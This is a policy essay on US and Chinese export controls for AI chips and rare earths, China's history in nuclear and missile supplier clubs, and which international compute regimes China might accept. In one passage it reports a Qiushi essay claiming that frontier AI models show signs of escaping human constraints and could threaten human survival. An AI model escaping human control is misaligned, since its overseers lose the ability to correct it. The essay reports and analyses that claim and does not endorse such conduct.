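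One defense of China's controls is that they serve non-proliferation. Rare earths have military uses, and a government may reasonably want to know whether its exports end up in missiles. The ban on dual-use exports to American military users fits this explanation well. The other controls fit it less well, because none of the treaties China cited as the international standard in its WTO complaint lists gallium or dysprosium. By the test China applied to the United States, these controls would also count as excessive.

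The truce also weakens this explanation, because dysprosium remains just as useful in missiles during negotiations. Xinhua's *China to optimize rare earth export controls, facilitate legitimate trade* (2025) reports a ministry spokesperson's statement that the October measures did not target any country, yet China suspended them in a deal with the United States. The replies partly undermine each other, because the more convincingly China describes its controls as retaliation, the harder it is to believe that they are ordinary non-proliferation measures. The United States has the same problem with its 50 percent rule, which it defended on security grounds and then suspended in the same deal.

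### What follows for the legal case

A WTO panel would not dismiss China's complaint just because China had broken the same rules. It would judge only the American measures, and a respondent cannot excuse a breach by showing that the complainant commits it too. Governments that object to China's controls can bring their own case. The European Union and Japan could do so fairly easily. The United States would find it awkward, because China would presumably invoke national security, and American lawyers maintain that no panel may review such a claim.

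China's conduct could still affect how a panel reads the treaty. China's Ministry of Commerce calls export controls on dual-use rare earths common international practice in *Ministry of Commerce*, a record of its answers published by the metals-market site SMM. The United States could quote this to support the argument, which Jaffe takes seriously, that governments have long treated security controls as legitimate. The quote would have limited force because controls on dual-use goods can be common without all being lawful, and later practice changes a treaty's meaning only if it shows that the parties agree, which China and the United States plainly do not.

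Parts of both systems would probably fail under the same legal reasoning. China's refusal to sell to the American military would have a good defence, since that restriction concerns goods that supply a military establishment. Its near-total ban on gallium sales to American buyers would have a similar weakness to the US presumption of denial for Chinese buyers, because in both cases the government refuses civilian customers without evidence about them. China could therefore be right about the chip controls and still lose a case over its own export controls.

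### What follows for the moral case

China's inconsistency does not make its argument false. If American controls do unjustified harm to civilian companies, they do so whether or not China harms civilian companies elsewhere. Thailand could make the same argument about its data centres without having to defend rare-earth controls. The charge of inconsistency mainly damages China's credibility as the self-declared defender of open supply chains.

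How much China's own export controls weaken its case depends on which principle it is claiming. A government can oppose a practice and still use it in self-defence until everyone stops without contradicting itself, just as a country can keep weapons while proposing disarmament. On that view, China's controls would be a regrettable answer to American ones. But if China means that no country should exploit its control of a supply chain, it has broken its own principle, and the manufacturers in third countries that ran out of magnets in 2025 have good reason to say so.

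The self-defence argument would be more convincing if China had offered to give up its controls if the United States ended its own. The truce gives the argument some support, because each government suspended part of its system when the other did. But China kept its licensing of gallium and seven rare earths, and MOFCOM described even the October measures as normal steps to refine its export control system. That suggests China intends its system to be permanent, whatever the United States does about chips.

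## How has China treated supplier clubs and supplier conditions so far?

China's conduct is better evidence than its protests of whether it would accept suppliers' rules, because a government can denounce such rules and still follow them. Since the 1990s China has joined two supplier clubs, failed to get into a third and stayed out of a fourth. Since 2025 it has also had to decide how many American chips to buy on American terms.

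In each case China may have objected to controls in principle, to being their target, to being excluded from the group that writes the rules, or to depending on a foreign supplier. Which objection applies matters for chips, because suppliers could admit China to the group or stop singling it out, but they could not easily end its dependence on them and still keep control.

### Joining the nuclear clubs

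Members of the Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group agree on lists of nuclear goods that they will export only under safeguards, meaning inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The Committee requires safeguards on the exports and the nuclear material they help produce. Since 1992 the Group has required safeguards on all nuclear activity in the receiving country, unless that country is one of the five recognised nuclear powers, which include China.

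In 1995 the United States began negotiating with China over a nuclear cooperation agreement that they had signed ten years earlier but never put into effect. It would let American companies sell reactors to China. Washington asked China to join one of the two clubs, and China became a full member of the Zangger Committee in October 1997. According to the US State Department's testimony to Congress, *China in the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG)*, China preferred the Committee because of a power reactor it was supplying to Pakistan at Chashma. Pakistan would accept inspections there but not at its weapons facilities, so the Group's rules would have prevented the sale.

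The American explanation, which fits the facts well, is that China accepted export controls as one of the conditions for getting American technology, and chose the supplier club whose rules did not restrict its business with Pakistan.

China then adopted much of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's system before it had any say in the Group's decisions. It based its nuclear export controls on the Group's list and banned help to facilities without safeguards, according to USINFO (2004), a US government information service. It formally applied to join on 26 January 2004, according to Kerr and Boese's *China Seeks to Join Nuclear, Missile Control Groups*, and the members admitted it that May in Gothenburg, Sweden. Chinese vice minister Zhang Huazhu said China's entry "contributes tremendously to the international non-proliferation effort", Xinhua's *China joins Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2004) reports.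 Lucas, in *China Enters the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, also welcomed it, because all five nuclear powers could now coordinate their controls with the other members.

Some members of the US Congress were less sure about admitting China. Ten days before the Gothenburg decision, the House International Relations Committee held a hearing on whether to support China's membership despite its ties with Pakistan, according to the Congressional Research Service (2005). The committee's chairman, Henry Hyde, wanted to know how China's entry might hinder the Group's work.

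### How China behaved as a member

Shortly before joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group, China signed a contract to build Pakistan a second reactor at Chashma, and the Group accepted this as an existing commitment. China later agreed to build a third and a fourth, arguing that an earlier agreement with Pakistan covered them. The United States disagreed, but the Group took no action. China has since built two larger reactors near Karachi and started a fifth at Chashma. It says the plants are for peaceful purposes and under IAEA safeguards, which is true, but the Group's rules also require safeguards on all other nuclear facilities in the country.

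China has been stricter about India, which also has nuclear weapons and has never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2008 China let the Group exempt India from its usual export rules. But when India sought full membership at the Seoul meeting in June 2016, China insisted that new members must have signed the treaty. The Group decides by consensus, so India stayed out. The Indian think tank ORF (2018) describes this as a shift in China's position since 2008. Many analysts infer that China was protecting Pakistan, which had also applied, but several other governments also wanted to agree on criteria before admitting any country outside the treaty.

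China's record in the nuclear supplier clubs gives little support to the idea that it rejects export controls in principle. It has belonged to one of these clubs for almost thirty years and, much like other powerful members, has interpreted the rules more leniently for a partner than for a rival.

The comparison with chips is limited because China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group as a supplier and a recognised nuclear power, and the Group's rules mostly restrict other countries' nuclear programmes. China has never had to accept a supplier club whose main purpose was to restrict China.

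### The missile regime and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The Missile Technology Control Regime rejected China's bid for membership. Since 1987 its members, originally Japan and six Western governments, have coordinated limits on exports of missiles that could deliver weapons of mass destruction, and of parts for those missiles. In the early 1990s China promised to follow the regime's original guidelines, but it would not commit to revisions that the members later made without it. This is fairly good evidence that China minded not being a member.

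China began talks about joining the Missile Technology Control Regime on 10 February 2004, two weeks after applying to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Kerr and Boese present both steps as efforts to demonstrate China's non-proliferation credentials. According to SpaceNews, the regime's members discussed China's application in Seoul that autumn but put off a decision, and they avoided the subject when they met in Spain a year later. China is still not a member of the regime.

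The main doubt was whether China would enforce its rules. The Arms Control Association's *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?* found that China's written rules were becoming more compatible with those of most members, but called its willingness to enforce them "questionable". It also noted that China had often interpreted its earlier missile promises legalistically. At the time, the United States was repeatedly sanctioning Chinese companies for their exports.

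China responded to the US sanctions much as it now responds to chip controls. Foreign Ministry spokesman Kong Quan said in September 2004 that China was "firm and rigorous" in opposing proliferation, and called the sanctions "wrong practices", according to the Arms Control Association (2004). The Commerce Ministry used the same phrase about American chip controls in June 2026. Kong argued that China already controlled its own missile exports and that Washington had no business punishing Chinese companies, but he did not object to controlling such exports.

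China has never joined the Wassenaar Arrangement, the club that would ordinarily deal with chips, and does not appear to have publicly explained why. But according to the Arms Control Association, China revised its control lists for nuclear, chemical, biological, missile and advanced conventional items, which brought its system closer to the standards of all the main clubs, including Wassenaar. RUSI's *China inside Nuclear Suppliers Group* also mentions contacts between China and the clubs.

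Two explanations for China's absence from the Wassenaar Arrangement seem plausible. Wassenaar replaced COCOM, the Cold War committee that restricted Western exports to China, so China may see it as a club formed partly against it. The existing members also have a reason to keep China out. They admit newcomers and change their control lists by consensus, so China could veto any new entry for AI chips if it joined. Russia has reportedly vetoed recent additions to the lists, according to SIPRI (2024), a Stockholm institute that studies arms control.

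### The peaceful-uses resolutions

Since 2021 China has taken its complaints about export controls to the UN General Assembly, where every country has a vote and none has a veto. The Assembly has adopted four non-binding Chinese resolutions on "promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security", in 2021, 2022, 2024 and December 2026.

The resolutions build on the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons treaties, which recognise members' right to take part in exchanges of technology for peaceful purposes. In the first three resolutions, the Assembly noted "with concern" that export controls were placing "undue" restrictions on such exchanges. SIPRI points out that none of the treaties obliges a country to transfer technology, and that all of them require the importing country to meet certain conditions first.

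China has been careful not to condemn all export controls. In 2021, according to CGTN, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Zhao Lijian said the first resolution urged countries to remove "excessive restrictions and discriminatory export controls" on developing countries' peaceful use of technology. The ministry says it wants a "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory non-proliferation and export control order". Such an order would still include export controls, but presumably a few suppliers would not run it.

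China's interest in a seat in the supplier clubs is clearest in the early texts. In 2022 the Assembly said the clubs "should be transparent and open to participation by all states". That would have changed them completely, because members can hardly agree to refuse sales to a buyer if every buyer must be admitted. China Daily quotes a Chinese representative named Li as saying that the first resolution had started an "open, inclusive dialogue" on peaceful uses and export control under the UN.

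By 2024 China had become less ambitious about the clubs and more critical of the United States. The third resolution asked only that the clubs be "transparent and inclusive, in line with their respective mandates". The 2022 text had said that undue restrictions "persist". The new one said they were "increasing" and included "unilateral coercive measures that violate international law". The Assembly adopted it on 2 December 2024, the same day the United States tightened its controls on memory and chipmaking equipment. China had submitted the draft well before then, so the timing was probably a coincidence.

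| Year | Votes in favour |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 78 |
| 2022 | 94 |
| 2024 | 105 |

SIPRI counts 15 countries that supported the 2024 resolution but not the 2022 one. Liberia and Nauru had voted against the earlier resolution, while Brazil and Colombia were among those that abstained. Four earlier supporters did not support the 2024 resolution. A committee approved the fourth resolution at the end of October 2026, and the full Assembly adopted it in early December. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun, quoted by Xinhua, said it had passed with a high vote but gave no figure.

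Guo also connected the fourth resolution to AI more directly, saying that rapid progress in AI was widening the technological gap between rich and poor countries and that abusing export controls to build a "technology iron curtain" was unpopular. A month earlier, his colleague Mao Ning had described the resolution as urging countries to avoid restrictions inconsistent with their own international obligations, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The United States could accept that wording, since it maintains that its chip controls meet its obligations.

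The opposition has come mostly from Western countries. The United States and 54 other countries voted against the first resolution in committee in 2021, according to Kristin Huang in the South China Morning Post. In 2022 the Czech delegate, speaking for the European Union, said the draft forced a false choice between peaceful uses and export controls, according to the United Nations. The delegate also said a report by the Secretary-General had found no evidence that existing controls were "excessive or undue". New Zealand voted no again in 2024 despite China's changes. Its delegate, Christine Nam, said the draft would still undermine efforts to stop the spread of weapons and sensitive technologies, according to *United Nations General Assembly*, published by New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade.

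Some opponents also cite studies finding that countries that adopt export controls trade more in high-technology goods. This is weak evidence that the controls are harmless, because rich industrial countries are more likely both to have controls and to trade in these goods. Other critics said more or less openly in 2024 that China's real grievance was Western restrictions on it, and that its policy of military-civil fusion was one of the main problems for export controls.

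SIPRI thinks the resolutions drew on wider discontent among developing countries, often over sanctions and national controls more than the clubs. The votes therefore don't measure opinion on AI chip controls, nor do they amount to a rejection of supplier clubs. Russia, Kazakhstan and South Africa each belong to at least one club and voted yes all three times. Brazil switched to yes in 2024, as it was finishing terms as chair of both the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the missile regime. China also stayed active in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and SIPRI saw few if any signs that the resolutions had harmed the clubs' work.

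### The summons of July 2025

China had to judge supplier conditions as a buyer once the United States began to license weaker Nvidia chips. On 31 July 2025, two weeks after Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 again, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, summoned the company and told it to explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks" and submit supporting documents, according to Fortune (2025). A backdoor is a hidden way for an outsider to access or control a system.

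*China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, from Geopolitechs, translates the regulator's two reasons for summoning the company. American lawmakers had called for tracking and location functions in exported chips, and American AI experts had said that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. The regulator did not name the experts or publish evidence that the H20 had either function. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would allow remote control.

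The regulator had better grounds for worrying about future chips than about the H20. Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia's H20 chip over "backdoor" concerns* (2025) notes that Representative Bill Foster had proposed a bill in May that would make Nvidia build tracking into its chips to prevent smuggling to China. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published a week before the summons, also recommended exploring ways to verify where advanced chips are. Neither meant that the H20 could already report its location, but a Chinese official could reasonably conclude from them that the United States wanted some control over chips after selling them.

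This is China's clearest objection so far to a particular technical condition. China objected more to dependence than to being targeted. If a foreign government could switch off the chips in a Chinese data centre, China would be vulnerable even if every country's chips had the same off switch and China had helped write the rules.

Analysts have suggested other motives. China may have wanted leverage in the trade talks, or an excuse to steer orders to Chinese chipmakers. The evidence does not rule out either, and the regulator could have had all three motives.

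### Discouraging purchases

Much less is public about what Chinese officials told their own companies, and most of it comes from news reports with unnamed sources. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20 chip, partly because US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had offended them by saying on television that Washington wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. In September it reported that China's internet regulator had told large companies to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip that Nvidia had made for China. Reuters reported in November that data centres with state funding had to use Chinese AI chips.

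China treated the stronger H200 less strictly, but it still kept most of the chips out. In July 2026 officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and other companies that they could buy a limited number, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, for training AI models. Beijing wanted them to use Chinese processors first for inference, which means running a model after training. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August under Chinese import licences granted case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company had to keep most of its American allowance, which may have been as high as 100,000 chips, outside the mainland.

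By early November, about 600,000 H200s were held up in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. The figures come from unnamed sources, and the responsible ministries did not comment.

If the figures are roughly right, Beijing was limiting China's supply of H200s more than Washington was. The United States had cleared about ten firms to buy them. Even at the higher reported allowance of 100,000 chips each, those firms could buy a million at most, and 600,000 chips were waiting at the border. China can no longer blame American controls for the absence of those chips, though it can still blame them for the absence of Nvidia's better Blackwell chips, which remain restricted.

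Chinese companies wanted more H200s than their government let in. By the end of October, a server with eight of them cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market, about three times as much as a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with US export rules. It is therefore mainly the state that wants independence from American suppliers, and companies go along with it to their own disadvantage.

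Chinese chips cannot yet match Nvidia's H200, which is especially useful for training when companies combine it with Nvidia's software. Beijing let in some American chips for training and reserved more of the inference work for domestic suppliers. Reuters attributes the limits on American chips to concern about dependence on US technology. That is probably right, but Beijing would have set much the same limits if it wanted only to protect Chinese chipmakers from competition.

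### What China accepted

China has accepted some supplier conditions. Under a 2004 understanding with the United States, American officials may visit Chinese buyers of controlled goods, and China's Commerce Ministry arranges the visits. The visits have often been slow and contentious. But in December 2022, days after China filed its WTO complaint, the US Bureau of Industry and Security removed about two dozen Chinese organisations from its unverified list after completing checks with the ministry's help. China evidently could accept inspections by a supplier when its own officials took part and the alternative was losing the trade.

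The licensed H200 sales are weaker evidence of the same pattern. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Those sales depended on American conditions such as testing in a US laboratory and checks on remote users. The Chinese government limited the number of chips but does not appear to have objected publicly to any individual condition, even though a regulator worried about backdoors might well distrust chips that had passed through an American laboratory.

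It is harder to say whether buyers kept to the terms. Procurement records show that Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has close ties to the Chinese military and is on the US blacklist, bought H200s in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). This does not prove that the government approved the purchase or that a licensed buyer passed the chips on, since some H200s reach China through intermediaries.

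Asked about the purchase, Mao said she was "not aware of the specific situation" and that China opposed "discriminatory lists of various kinds", according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026). She did not promise to look into it. China may tolerate American conditions that a company accepts to buy chips, but it does not accept that Washington has the right to decide which Chinese institutions are ineligible.

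On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, so it is unclear whether Chinese import limits, American policy or Nvidia's own plans caused it. When a reporter asked for China's view the next day, Guo replied that China had already explained its position on American chips many times, according to Beijing Daily's *英伟达停止向中国供应H200芯片，外交部回应* (2026). A day earlier, Guo had accused the United States of coercion over the remote-access rule. The contrast suggests that China cared more about Chinese companies' access to computing power abroad than about chip shipments it was already limiting.

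A clearer test of the tracking issue may be coming from outside China. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require non-American companies that rent out AI computing power to use its Fleet Intelligence software, to help detect smuggling and diversion, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Chinese companies rent from such firms in Southeast Asia, so some of their computing may soon run on chips that Nvidia helps to monitor. China does not appear to have responded by early December. Its regulator summoned Nvidia in 2025 over chip functions that the company said did not exist, but those chips were for data centres in China, where the government can block them.

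## Which compute regimes might China accept, and which would it reject?

China has never had to answer a serious offer to join a compute regime, so its likely answer has to be inferred from its conduct and its complaints about the current controls. Chinese officials usually make these complaints together, but it helps to separate them because a change that addresses one may not address the others.

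### Five objections

- Purpose: the United States restricts chips to keep its lead, whatever it claims about military danger.
- Target: the strictest rules apply to China and a few other countries, while most buyers get better terms.
- Who decides: a few supplier states write the rules, and the buyers have no say.
- Reach: the rules bind companies in third countries that never agreed to them.
- Dependence: Chinese users would rely on goods that a rival government could cut off, monitor or disable.

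The first four recur in China's WTO complaint, the ministry's protests and the Global AI Governance Initiative. Dependence appears less often in official statements and more in China's actions, such as questioning Nvidia about backdoors and then holding back imports of chips Washington had licensed.

Some of these objections would be much easier to meet than others. Washington could stop singling out China by rewriting a list of countries. To meet the objection about purpose, it would have to stop wanting a lead, which it shows no sign of doing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

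### Five regimes

The possible arrangements range from the present system, slightly enlarged, to a world agency:

1. **US licensing extended to allies.** Allied governments copy the American rules, and Washington decides when to change them.
2. **A supplier club without China.** The United States, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan agree on common lists and conditions. China is only a buyer.
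3. **A supplier club with China as a member.** China helps write the lists and applies them to its own exports.
4. **A reciprocal US-China agreement.** Both countries accept limits on chips or on the training of AI models, and each can verify that the other complies.
5. **An international agency.** Most countries join, and the agency sets rules and inspects large data centres everywhere, including in the United States.

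Each entry in the table is an inference about whether an objection would survive, because China does not appear to have commented on these designs.

| Objection | US licensing with allies | Club without China | Club with China | US-China agreement | International agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Remains | Probably remains | Weaker | Depends on the limit | Mostly met |
| Target | Remains | Probably remains | Met on paper | Met | Met |
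| Who decides | Remains | Remains | Met for China | Met for China | Met, unless suppliers control it |
| Reach | Remains | Remains | Remains, but China may mind less | Depends on the terms | Weaker |
| Dependence | Remains | Remains | Remains | Depends on how inspectors verify it | Weaker at best |
| Likely answer | Rejection, with some purchases | Rejection, with some purchases | Acceptance possible | Acceptance possible on some terms | Support in principle, resistance to strong powers |

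"Rejection, with some purchases" is roughly how China treats the H200 now.

### The hard cases

Chinese officials would probably treat a club without China as a new COCOM, even if it treated all outsiders alike, for example by setting the same cap on chip sales to every non-member. Few other non-members could use enough chips to reach such a cap, so in practice it would restrict China and hardly anyone else.

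Membership in a chip suppliers' group would not necessarily get China any chips. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group promise not to sell certain goods without safeguards, but they don't promise to sell to each other. The United States could belong to the same chip group as China and keep refusing licences for exports to China under its own law. China would gain a say, and perhaps a veto, over exports to other countries.

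China would have more to offer a club that also covered materials, because it supplies few advanced AI chips but dominates the supply of gallium and rare earths. Common rules for the whole supply chain would limit the power of Washington and Beijing to cut each other off, which the trade truce already does crudely and temporarily. China might also object less to binding third countries if it helped write the rules, since its own October 2025 rare-earth controls would have bound companies in Japan and Germany.

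The hardest question for a US-China agreement is what counts as an equal limit. Suppose the United States had ten units of computing power and China had two. A freeze would formally treat both alike but preserve a five-to-one American lead, which is what China accuses Washington of wanting. A common ceiling of five would let China grow and force the United States to shut down half its capacity. A limit on the size of any single training run would fall between the two. Neither country could train a model above the limit, but the United States could still do more runs at once and serve more users.

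States have sometimes accepted unequal limits. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan agreed to three tons of capital ships for every five that Britain and the United States each had. Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. China would be less likely than Japan was to accept an inferior ratio, because its computing power is growing and a fixed ratio would make it forgo more of that growth each year.

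Verification could bring back the problem of dependence. If inspectors relied on a reporting function built into Nvidia's chips, China would be accepting a feature much like the one its internet regulator summoned Nvidia about in 2025. Mauricio Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes other methods, including separate monitoring devices attached to the chips and programmes for whistleblowers. China could more easily accept a device that engineers from both countries had taken apart and examined. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that many of these technologies still have to be built or tested.

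An agency would do more to settle who decides than to reduce dependence, because it would have no chip factories. The IAEA faced a similar problem with reactor fuel and set up a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for members that lose their commercial supply. A chip reserve would work less well, because uranium stays usable in storage, while today's best chip may be two generations old by the time a country needs it.

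All the stronger regimes would also require inspections, and China might object to these on sovereignty grounds even if the rules were equal. The best evidence that it could accept them is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which China ratified in 1997. Under that treaty, international inspectors visit civilian chemical plants in China, as they do in the United States. But China was not racing to catch up in chemical weapons, and a chemical plant has fewer secrets worth stealing than a laboratory training an advanced model.

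### What published proposals assume about China

Western researchers have published several designs for international control of computing power. The designs differ a good deal in how they would get China's consent, and some do not need it at the start.

Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes a coalition that would begin with the United States and its allies. Members would regulate their own advanced AI, share its benefits widely and coordinate to stop non-members from undercutting them. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered nuclear technology to countries that accepted conditions on its use. The early stages would look to China much like a supplier club that excludes it, though the promise to share benefits might win over some of the developing countries that China is courting.

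*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes a regime that relies more on pressure. A new international organisation would certify whether each country regulates AI adequately. Members would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could deny those countries chips. The same standards would apply to everyone, so China could not fairly call them discriminatory if it had helped write them. But the penalties would also apply to countries that never joined.

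Access to American chips may now be a much weaker inducement for China to accept a compute regime, because Beijing may not want very many of them. If it wanted as many as it could get, it probably would not have left hundreds of thousands of licensed H200s in Hong Kong. China might respond differently to better chips, or to a supply that Washington could not easily interrupt.

Other proposals start from a danger that China and the United States share. The most ambitious is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in 2025 by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US group that warns of human extinction from AI. Under the agreement, a coalition led by the two countries would prohibit training runs above a fixed amount of computation, track AI chips and verify how they are used. Much of the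 text covers verification, so that the agreement does not depend on trust between the two countries. Scher and colleagues assume that both governments will come to fear superintelligence more than falling behind, but concede that the political will does not yet exist.

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) addresses a narrower obstacle, the risk that inspection would expose a country's secrets. Under its proposal, chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. The developer would keep records of the training run, and inspectors would check the snapshots against them. Inspectors would also need to trace chips from the factory to prevent undeclared stockpiles. Tracing is easier while a few companies make nearly all the chips. As Chinese production grows, China would have to open its own factories to inspectors or at least let them count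 the output.

### What Chinese scholars and officials have written about limits

Some Chinese experts have supported rules based on computing power, mostly transparency rules. In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists, including the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and called on governments to register AI models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or capability. The same year, a group of Chinese legal scholars drafted an AI law that would have placed extra duties on developers of the largest models, using computing power as one measure of size. Registration lets a government see who is training what without limiting how much they train, and neither proposal included an international cap.

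Official documents and commentators outside government generally treat computing power as something the world needs more of. In September 2026 Zhou Li wrote that the industry now sees electricity, rather than chips, as the hard limit on the growth of computing power. Zhou also argued that the gap between Chinese and American models was narrowing, and cited the Kimi K3 model's fourth place among 189 in one independent ranking. If Zhou is right about electricity, chip controls will matter less over time, and China is well placed because it can build power plants quickly. But the price of H200s on China's unofficial market suggests that Chinese companies are still very short of chips.

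On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published an essay on AI risk under the name Qing Yuan. Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion", a rapid, self-reinforcing improvement in AI, systems could develop goals that humans didn't expect and even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan adds that no country can manage such risks alone.

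Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in so authoritative an outlet, according to jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*. jacquesthibs cautions that some may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and notes that it does not call for slowing down. Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of these risks before the essay appeared, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

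The remedies in the *Qiushi* essay are much milder than the danger it describes. Qing Yuan wants safety "red lines", early warning, emergency response and AI that always stays under human control, but does not say where the red lines should be. The essay mentions computing power only as something that developing countries lack and richer ones should help provide. Since broad agreement is unlikely soon, Qing Yuan would begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. A limit on advanced AI training would be among the most sensitive subjects, so under this plan it would come near the end.

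Qing Yuan also attacks unilateral export controls and "club-style" circles that bypass the UN, and blames them for damaging the trust needed for joint risk assessment and controls on military AI. Qing Yuan argues that every country should be free to choose how it governs AI, rather than follow a single regulatory template. This position would not rule out a treaty with a few common prohibitions, but it would be hard to reconcile with an agency that could tell Chinese laboratories how to train their models.

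The essay gives China's leadership an argument for accepting restraint regardless of who is ahead, because a model that escaped human control would threaten China wherever it was trained. But Qing Yuan does not conclude that China should accept limits on computing power, and no official appears to have done so since.

### The US-China talks of 2026

The US and Chinese governments discussed AI for much of 2026 but mostly left out chips. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that neither side's account of the May meeting in Beijing explicitly mentioned technology competition. By July, according to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators were saying that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing its advantage, and they expected Washington to tighten controls anyway.

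On 20 September Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country alert the other to AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said the talks excluded export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. The official Chinese account, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), did not mention the proposal and said only that the two sides had discussed AI.

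China accepted within the week. During Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also established a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that the White House did not say what counts as an incident. As of mid-November, the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

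Before the next summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. This seems broader than the understanding Biden and Xi reached in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese account reports that Xi called for coordination on security risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it includes nothing specific about the military (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026).

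China did not make these talks conditional on access to chips. It agreed to the incident channel even though Washington had refused to discuss export controls, and it went ahead with the Shenzhen summit three days after the remote-access rule came out. Chinese officials can evidently negotiate on safety separately from chip access when the safety measures require little of China. The incident channel does not require either country to train smaller models, admit inspectors or give up any chips, so the talks are very weak evidence of whether China would accept a real limit.

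The talks are more informative about the United States than about China. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation of AI, saying it could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The day after the summit, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave little detail. If an international agency for computing power were proposed now, the United States would probably reject it before China had to decide.

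### Two readings of China's position

On the discrimination reading, China objects to unfair controls and would accept fair ones. Its officials usually criticize "discriminatory" or "excessive" restrictions rather than all restrictions, and China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group once the members agreed to admit it. If this reading is right, China would be willing to join a similar group for chips as a full member and to accept limits that applied equally to the United States. Its protests should also weaken if Washington adopted rules that treated all countries alike.

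If China refused a credible offer of equal limits, especially without proposing an alternative, that would be strong evidence against the reading that it only wants fair access. China's restrictions on H200 imports are already some evidence against it, since a country that only wanted fair access should have welcomed more chips. They are not decisive, because the H200 terms were discriminatory and China has never had the chance to turn down chips on equal terms.

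One reading is that China mainly wants to catch up, and argues for fairness mostly because the argument suits a country in its position. China would then reject any regime while it is behind, because limits would keep it behind, and it would need no regime once it could make enough good chips itself. Bessent suggested something like the first point when he said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips. He also thought China was "probably many years behind".

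Nuclear arms control offers a precedent. When the Trump administration wanted China to join its talks with Russia in 2020, the Chinese diplomat Fu Cong said China would gladly take part if the United States first cut its arsenal to China's level, which he did not expect to happen. China has since enlarged its own arsenal considerably. If it treats computing power the same way, it will probably keep agreeing to dialogues and alert channels while avoiding binding numerical limits, and keep replacing American chips even when Washington offers better ones.

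If China accepted a cap, or intrusive inspections of its largest data centres, while it was still clearly short of chips, that would be strong evidence against this reading. Even a detailed Chinese proposal for a limit would be surprising. The most likely reason for such a move is the fear of losing control that Qing Yuan describes, because it would give China something to gain from restraint before it had caught up.

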